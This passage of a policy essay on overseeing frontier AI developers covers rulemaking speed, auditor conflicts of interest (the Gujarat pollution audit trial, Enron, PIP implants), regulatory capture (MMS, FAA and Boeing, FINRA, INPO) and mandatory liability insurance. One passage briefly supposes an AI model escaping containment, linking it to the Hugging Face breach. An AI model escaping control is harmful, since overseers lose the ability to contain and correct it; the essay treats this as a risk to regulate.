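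The industry body's dates are optimistic because they leave no time for writing the draft or answering comments. If the rule took as long as the grid standard did, it would take effect around August 2030.

Emergency powers are by far the quickest way to stop a model, but each order covers only particular models and soon expires. After the first 45 days, it would take four consecutive 90-day orders under the FRONTIER Act to keep a model off the market until the industry body's rule was ready in December. It would take 17 to keep the model off the market until an average agency rule took effect.

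An agency can also issue a binding rule for every developer without first asking for comments if it has good cause, such as an emergency, according to GAO. Agencies usually ask for comments afterwards, as they did for 99% of the interim final rules in a September 2026 GAO review. The procedure does not seem unusual, since agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major expedited rules issued over 12 years, according to Legis1. The agency would still need time to write the rule, and a court could strike it down if it found the emergency unconvincing, but developers could face a binding rule long before December.

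### Are private bodies really faster?

Thomas argues that an industry body can write rules faster than an agency because its members know the technology. But the processes for writing the grid and European standards had plenty of experts, who still took a long time to agree, which suggests that a lack of knowledge is often not the cause of delay. Thomas's proposed body might be faster, since its staff would draft the rules and a board would approve them without a ballot of all the members.

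Government approval could then use up much of the time saved. In the table, the agency's review takes 240 of the industry body's 359 days. Some securities rules avoid this wait by taking effect on filing, as several exchanges' data-feed fees did before the SEC (2021) suspended them. Rules from the body Thomas proposes could not do this, because the agency would have to approve every one first. Congress could give the agency a much shorter deadline, but the agency would then need enough experts to judge a technical rule in a few weeks.

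Thomas's idea of letting the agency set deadlines has better support, because an industry body can evidently move faster when a government agency insists. FERC set deadlines for six of the 12 projects that NERC finished during its review period, and NERC shortened those projects' comment periods to meet the deadlines. In 2024 NERC's board also twice used special powers to complete standards that FERC had ordered, after the normal process failed to produce agreement. The board had held those powers for more than a decade without using them.

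But cutting consultation has drawbacks. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CMS reported that several committee members warned these emergency measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Respondents to NERC's survey also wanted a faster process, but many wanted to keep open comment periods and a role for everyone affected.

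Consultation doesn't always improve a rule. Two individuals told FERC that the grid standard would require utilities to detect intruders but not to do enough in response. FERC approved the standard unchanged and encouraged NERC to work on responses later. But developers would sit on an AI industry body's board, so it would hear from them even without a public consultation. Skipping consultation to save time would mostly exclude everyone else.

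Congress could let either kind of body adopt a temporary rule at once and take comments while it was in force. The rule could expire after a year unless the body confirmed it through the full process. A year would be just enough time for the industry body in the table. An agency would also need a firm deadline from Congress, because at the average pace GAO found, the temporary rule would expire three years before the permanent one was ready.

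## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

Even a rule that takes effect quickly protects nobody if the auditor who applies it has a financial reason to pass everyone. Under most of the American proposals, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. This creates a client-pays conflict, because an auditor that failed the developer could lose a client.

### What honesty costs the auditor

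The conflict of interest is likely to change an auditor's verdict when the expected cost of an honest report is higher than that of a false pass. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Reporting this has an expected cost of q × F × T, where q is the chance of losing the client, F is the yearly fee and T is the number of years the work would otherwise have lasted. Passing the developer anyway has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the chance that somebody exposes the false pass and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, damages and other business.

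Let q = 0.5, F = $4 million, T = 5, p = 0.02 and L = $100 million. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $10 million (0.5 × $4 million × 5), while a false pass costs it an expected $2 million (0.02 × $100 million). An auditor that cared only about money would pass the developer. The table shows how two reforms change the result.

| | Cost of an honest fail | Cost of a false pass | Advantage of honesty |
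|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor, few re-checks (q = 0.5, p = 0.02) | $10 million | $2 million | −$8 million |
| Someone else assigns the auditor (q = 0, p = 0.02) | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Developer chooses, frequent re-checks (q = 0.5, p = 0.2) | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Both reforms (q = 0, p = 0.2) | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |

Either reform makes an honest audit cheaper for the auditor than a false pass, but with assignment alone the difference is only $2 million. A developer could still buy a false pass with a bribe or consulting contract worth slightly more than that. With both reforms, it would have to offer more than $20 million.

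The example leaves out the auditor's conscience, which favours honesty. It also leaves out the cost of the work. An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee and little fear of a re-check could save money by skipping the tests.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The scheme's safeguards included a limit of three years in a row with the same audit firm and the state's power to strike off auditors that filed false reports. But by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably skipped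 some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

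- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

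Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, in which the plant was the auditor's client. They did not use the results to reward or punish anyone. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

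The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

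Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

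A second arm of the experiment tested more frequent government inspections on a larger group of about 960 plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report for the trial's funder, gives preliminary results. Teams of recently retired government staff raised the average number of inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations to these plants, but costly penalties such as closures did not rise significantly. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The difference in results between the two arms could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that private auditors work better than public inspectors.

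The study also doesn't show which part of the new audit system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. They think the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side, and without assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The bonus may have had its own effect, since auditors' pollution readings under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus was introduced.

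The reforms were cheap. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about $400 more per plant each year and that the re-checks added $180. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but that estimate was so rough that they could not rule out a net benefit of zero.

The blogger gulzar05 (2017) objects in *The plumbing of third party audits* that committed researchers supervised the re-checks and that a weak public agency could not keep up such an elaborate system. Gujarat has shown that part of the system can work at scale. In 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors at random, and plants now pay a fixed price. But assigning auditors is the easy part of the system, and J-PAL gives no figures for the audits' accuracy since then.

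### Credit ratings, Enron and breast implants

The client-pays conflict has done far more damage in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that did not get the top grade could take the bundle to a more lenient agency. According to Scholl, agencies that refused to take part would have lost business immediately, while penalties were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival.

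Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this explanation. Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so some of the agency's staff had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as the formula q × F × T would predict.

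Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, which gave it more to lose by upsetting the client. Andersen's other clients then left, which destroyed the firm. The risk of losing the whole firm had not kept the audits honest. One possible reason is that exposure seemed unlikely. Another is that the partners who handled Enron would have felt the loss of its fees most directly, while the whole firm shared the risk of a scandal.

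Sometimes L is very small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. If that were the auditor's only loss in the invented example, a false pass would cost it less than honesty, even if exposure were certain.

The German safety company TÜV Rheinland's certification of breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a different kind of failure. PIP filled the implants with industrial-grade silicone, and more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them before they were withdrawn in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that TÜV Rheinland maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

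TÜV had a reasonable legal argument. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out that French criminal courts also found that PIP had defrauded TÜV's subsidiary.

But France's highest civil court held in 2018 that a certifier must act when there is evidence that a manufacturer may not be complying, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). In 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Aix court was the first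 French appeal court to hold TÜV liable, and a Paris court had not yet ruled on the same question, according to a statement by the Cour d’appel d’Aix-en-Provence (2021).

The case is better evidence about the limits of narrow audits than about the effect of companies paying their auditors, because a certifier that checks only a company's procedures can honestly certify a dangerous product. The court's test was also simple enough for an AI auditor to copy. The auditor could compare the computing power a developer has bought with the training runs it has declared.

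### Did the reforms work?

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that the SEC supervises. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In the example's terms, the reform raised p and L and left q mostly unchanged.

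The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the rest at least once every three years. By law, it must publish a report on each inspection. The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. A deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also picks many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

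For the four biggest firms, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that it fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

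Two decades of PCAOB inspections have therefore not made weak audits rare. The inspections may have prevented many more, but there is no control group from which to estimate how many.

The latest improvement is also hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend predicted a 2025 rate of 14% to 17%, and that the drop to 8% was far too large to be luck. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits this is speculation. Outsiders cannot check because the law keeps the process confidential.

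A falling deficiency rate can mean better auditors or more lenient inspectors. If Congress creates a body to inspect AI auditors, it could make the two easier to tell apart by requiring that body to publish how many draft staff findings its leaders changed, and why.

Reforms elsewhere did not go much further. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront, and Congress later limited the other services they could sell, but issuers could still choose which agency rated them. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

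### Pooled fees, random assignment and inspection for AI

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds AI evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A pool would stop a developer from withholding a fee after a bad report. But a developer that still chose its own evaluator could pick a more lenient one next time, so someone else also needs to assign the evaluators.

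Even with both, developers would still control access to their models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can also face legal threats. To bring q close to zero, the law would have to give the assigned auditor a right of access.

The Gujarat bonus suggests an answer to Scholl's objection that random assignment would stifle better tests. Auditors there competed on accuracy instead of for clients, and a public body could likewise give more accurate AI auditors higher pay or more assignments. But it would need a way to measure accuracy. Engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by taking a second sample from the same chimney, whereas nobody can measure the true chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

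Re-checks could still show whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether a second team gets the same results. Models with planted weaknesses would also test the auditor's skill. In their companion report, Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar idea by the economist Rahman, who compares it to putting an extra $20 in a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought the idea might be impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage plants to pollute more. It should be easier to use for AI, since the developer would not have to release the altered model.

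*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing other safeguards from established kinds of auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on the other services an auditor can provide to a developer it audits, and a waiting period before staff can move between the two. Because experts are scarce, it suggests that a developer's recent employees could work on an audit in a narrow technical role when a long wait would be too restrictive. These rules would make it harder to disguise a bribe as a consulting contract or a job offer, but an auditor that followed them all could still lose its client for being strict.

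In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. Each group would then risk embarrassment if it missed something that another found, which would raise p without a government inspector. The groups would have to publish separately for this to work, and a developer could still choose groups that it expected to be lenient.

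### Weil's mandatory insurance

Under Weil's plan for compulsory liability insurance, the insurer would assess the risk instead of a certifier. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but a lenient insurer would have to cover the resulting claims itself. It would have to do so even if nobody had shown that its assessment was wrong, although an injured person would still have to win in court or negotiate a settlement.

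Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and he thinks this works because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers. Many victims of an AI accident, however, would have no connection to the developer or its customers.

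Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, would prompt a new assessment. An insurer could insist on better security as a condition of cover and charge more if a developer would not let it examine a model. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires little knowledge of AI. Weil answers the objection that nobody has the data to set prices by citing satellites and nuclear reactors, which insurers covered before either had any history of losses.

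This would probably work well for accidents of ordinary size, but it works much less well when the loss is larger than the insurer can pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The average yearly damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's average payout is only $10 million. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save the public an average of $500 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

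Weil accepts this limit, noting an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He wants the government to keep watching the most extreme risks, and insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones. He also suggests three ways to extend liability:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. That would give each company a reason to watch its rivals.
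- The government could cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. This would help victims, but it would not make an insurer more careful, because taxpayers would bear the extra loss.
- Courts could award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that might have happened. A company could then pay for recklessness while it still had the money, although a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur.

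Weil adds that the precautions that prevent small losses also prevent large ones. This is convincing for containment, since better isolation might have prevented the Hugging Face breach and could also stop a more dangerous escape. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because insurers are unlikely to see many small claims from failed attempts and so would have little to learn from before a catastrophe. Mandatory insurance also depends on developers being liable. Under Ball's safe harbour, an insurer would seldom pay for the misuse of a model, so it would have little reason to guard against it.

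### A market with a handful of developers

The Gujarat study covered hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers and not many more qualified evaluators. This makes the client-pays conflict worse in one way, because a strict auditor could alarm its other clients as well as the one it failed. If an honest verdict in the first example also brought a 10% chance of losing each of four other developers, its expected cost to the auditor would rise from $10 million to $18 million. Re-checks alone would then have to catch more than 18% of false passes to make honesty more profitable than a false pass.

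Random assignment would also be less effective with five developers and three qualified auditors, because each auditor would soon audit the same companies again and its staff might hope to work for one of them later. Assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor over a bad report.

Re-checking would be easier, though. Gujarat re-checked a fifth of its auditors' readings, but an agency with six developers to cover could afford to re-check part of every audit. Ten re-checks a year on the scale of METR's investigation at OpenAI would cost about $4 million in computing, plus staff, very little compared with what developers spend.

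Today's evaluators may also be less tempted by fees than Gujarat's auditors were. Duflo and colleagues had no data on the large, mostly nonprofit institutions that audited the state's biggest plants, but suspected that these institutions misreported less. Many AI evaluators are also nonprofits, and for them the fear of losing access is probably a bigger problem than fees. Fees will matter more if compulsory audits draw in auditing firms that need the income.

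The 80% fall in false reports is therefore a poor forecast for AI, where the truth is harder to measure and the same few people deal with each other repeatedly. The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant was no longer their client, and that finding is more likely to carry over. The plants' response, which was to pollute less, is also more likely to carry over, but only if AI developers expect an accurate report to have consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was known to cut off their electricity.

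## Capture in agencies and self-regulatory bodies

Gujarat's pollution regulator had no clients to lose, yet it went on accepting audits it knew were unreliable. A public agency can come to favour the companies it oversees even if they pay it nothing, which is called capture. An inspector who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. An agency that learns about a technology mainly from the companies that make it may adopt their view of the risks without anyone intending it. Lobbyists can talk officials into weakening or delaying a rule, and politicians who want jobs or tax revenue can press an agency to leave an industry alone. Established companies may also ask for strict rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Critics can therefore accuse an AI company of capture whether it opposes regulation or asks for it.

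### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought an industry would usually prefer barriers against rivals to subsidies, because it would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

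Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the states. They were looser where farmers had more trucks and where rail freight travelled farther, so that railways faced less competition from trucks. Both results fit his theory, but limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were simply trying to protect the roads.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler and his followers inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so this method will nearly always find a culprit. They would require anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

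- Say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to plausibly explain a good part of it.

One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would grow friendlier to the railways with age. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what Olney expected, not that the commission was captured.

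They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation or a completely new regulator, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, but people often use it to argue for abolishing one.

The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. Engstrom (2013) notes that every claim of capture depends on some view of what that interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the intent of the laws Congress has passed. That would help little with frontier AI today, because Congress has not said how much risk it will accept. A statute with clear goals would make it easier to prove that an AI regulator had departed from them.

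### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started one of the worst oil spills in American history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was responsible for offshore safety. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. The agency brought in about $13 billion a year, according to Time's *Washington's Revolving Door*.

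Capture seemed an obvious explanation. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that MMS employees shared drugs and sex with people from energy companies. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* places the illegally close relationships in a program that handled royalties, so they are poor evidence about safety inspections. A second report, in May 2010, was more relevant because it found that an inspector in Louisiana had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with the company.

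The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) explains in *Changing Business as Usual* that MMS had adopted many of its rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main writer of technical standards and its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. API also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every company to maintain a complete safety management system. The department announced that rule only after the spill, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach.

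The evidence on this rule comes close to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. Regulators thought the rule would make drilling safer, API worked to stop it, and MMS gave way for years. Other gaps may have been due to ignorance rather than capture. No regulation specified how to run the pressure test that the rig's crew misread, or what counted as passing it. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), the commission's co-chairs told Congress that regulators lacked the resources or expertise to deal with some of the causes of the blowout.

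Graham and Reilly also blamed politicians, whose demand for lease revenue pushed MMS in the same direction as the industry did. Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster* that MMS looks at first glance like the clearest recent case of capture, but that observers paid more attention to why it was captured than to the extent of the capture. If elected officials wanted oil and revenue, an agency that favoured drilling was partly doing what they asked.

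The Interior Department soon divided MMS's work. The commission wanted Congress to go further and create an independent safety authority, whose head would serve a fixed term spanning more than one presidency. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term would offer much less protection. Separating safety from promotion is still possible, but most of the AI bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. If AI exports became a national priority, the regulator could face much the same pressure as MMS did.

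### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

*Changing Business as Usual* cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. The FAA let engineers employed by aircraft makers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf. The safety record seemed to justify this. Between the 1950s and 1991, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, although airlines were making at least ten times as many flights.

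The FAA had once appointed these engineers at Boeing individually, and they had reported to FAA staff. From 2009, before the commission wrote this, Boeing selected them and they answered to Boeing managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Fewer than 50 FAA employees supervised about 1,500 people at Boeing who did certification work.

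The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described two further problems. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding engineers who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on some safety questions after Boeing objected. The first finding concerns the company's control over people who were supposed to represent the government, while the second suggests capture of the agency itself.

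Neither Boeing's deception nor the FAA's delegation fully explains what went wrong in certifying the 737 MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. A completely independent agency could have been deceived too, but the FAA had made deception easier by leaving so much of the work to Boeing. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently.

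Decades of falling aviation accident rates are a reason not to reject all delegation, but the terms of delegation matter more. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers whom companies choose for delegated work and prohibited companies from interfering with them. An AI regulator that relied on private auditors would need the same two rules. Developers would also have to report important changes made after an assessment, such as letting a model reason for longer or giving it new tools. Otherwise the auditor might have approved a much less capable system than the one the public uses.

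### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA's history shows that an industry body can fail in similar ways. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and investors paid the difference. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police the dealers, but it also owned Nasdaq, so it too had a reason to keep the industry happy. The SEC had to step in, and its investigation led to the 1996 order that gave the public a majority on the board.

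The fraud of Bernard Madoff, which collapsed in December 2008, is harder to classify. It was the largest of its kind, and incompetence may explain much of why both an industry body and an agency missed it. Madoff had once been chairman of Nasdaq, and his brokerage was a member of FINRA, whose examiners had visited it regularly. FINRA later pointed out that it had no authority over the investment advice business through which he ran the fraud. The SEC did have authority, but its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated them competently. The inspector general found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff.

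FINRA created an office for whistleblowers in response. Thomas counts this capacity for reform in its favour, and notes that each time the SEC has compared SROs with the alternatives, it has concluded that the SROs' expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. However, the SEC has a stake in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to find the staff and money to oversee all those brokers itself. Critics still say that FINRA discloses too little about its work, and people under investigation lack the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a criminal case.

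The record does not support the view that FINRA is a front for the industry, or that government supervision keeps it honest. The SEC corrected the pricing scandal only after outside researchers had exposed it. An AI body's supervisor should not have to wait for outsiders to expose a problem, especially since they cannot observe a model in development the way they could observe share prices.

### Why INPO worked

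Supporters of industry oversight have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities created it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. As of 2010, it inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility under inspection. INPO matched industry salaries, which helped it avoid the shortage of expertise common at public agencies.

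INPO relied mainly on embarrassment. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The utilities' mutual insurance company could also see the grades, and charged less for plants with good ones.

The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO pressed the owner with letters, meetings and more inspections, but was not satisfied with the response. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several executives eventually lost their jobs. INPO's criticism mattered much more once the plant needed the NRC's permission to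 reopen.

According to the oil spill commission, emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s and radiation accident rates fell by a factor of six. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC, insurers and the utilities were also working on safety, and nobody can say how much each contributed. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public cannot check them. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned the rigour of some inspections.

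The table compares the conditions that seem to have helped INPO with those in frontier AI.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all of them | Yes; Three Mile Island stopped the industry's expansion for decades | Partly; an accident could bring rules for everyone, but customers could also move to a rival |
| A public regulator can shut down an operation | Yes, the NRC | No dedicated regulator; Commerce has improvised with export controls |
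| Insurers reward good grades | Yes | No comparable system |
| Members can share what they know | Mostly; they used similar designs and rarely competed for customers | Much less; they are direct rivals with valuable secrets |
| Members agree on how to measure safety | Largely; they could count shutdowns and radiation exposure | No settled tests for catastrophic risk |
| Members are few and can pay for experts | Yes | Yes |

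AI developers clearly meet only the last condition. They are more like oil companies than nuclear operators. The commission supported creating an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies used fast-changing technology, guarded secrets from one another and feared antitrust lawsuits. It also insisted that the new body be separate from API, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within API in 2011.

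Congress could create some of the missing conditions, most importantly a regulator with the power to halt a model. Weil's compulsory insurance could supply another. Industry oversight has a poor record without such powers behind it. From 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would at first resemble that program more than it would INPO.

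### Do AI companies want rules that keep out rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. This charge of entrenchment applies Stigler's theory to AI. Leading developers have asked for regulation, and a rule that costs every company the same amount adds proportionally more to the costs of the smallest. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 20% to those of one that spends $100 million.

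Other industries show that a rule can favor large companies even when it does some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's examples, which are the testing requirements for new drugs and the banking reforms of 2010. Both aimed at safety, but large companies could bear the costs more easily, and many smaller banks closed.

Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to develop, so compliance costs would keep out almost no one. Most of the proposals, including Anthropic's, also exempt small companies. Even Stigler acknowledged that regulation can favor small companies. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small companies had political influence out of proportion to their size.

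The charge is therefore weak as a claim about compliance costs, but it is stronger where established companies help decide which models need approval or how long approval takes. A startup with one model and a few months of money could fail while waiting for a licence, whereas a large company could keep earning money from its older products. Thomas's register of open-weight models deserves particular scrutiny, because free models are among the leading developers' cheapest competitors. A government agency would run the register, which should help.

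Carpenter and Moss would also want proof of intent, which Sacks did not provide. Anthropic may sincerely fear its own technology and still expect to gain from regulation. The same standard should apply to opponents of regulation. Meta and Nvidia had money at stake when their chief executives spoke out against a public-private regulator, and the order stalled soon afterwards, but the timing alone does not prove that they caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens rules "corrosive", to distinguish it from the kind that shuts out competitors. The United States has few binding rules for frontier AI, so corrosive capture seems the more immediate danger, though a strict licensing law could reverse that.

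### Safeguards for either kind of body

Several remedies for capture apply to both public and private overseers. The most basic is to give the overseer no other role that rewards it for pleasing the industry. MMS also collected oil revenue, API also lobbied, and FINRA's predecessor also owned a stock market. An AI overseer should not promote exports, sell consulting or lobby for its members.

An enforcement body also needs enough knowledge to challenge what a company tells it. The FAA and MMS both lacked that knowledge, and stricter ethics rules would not have provided it. Some of the body's staff should therefore repeat part of the developer's tests, even when private auditors do most of the auditing.

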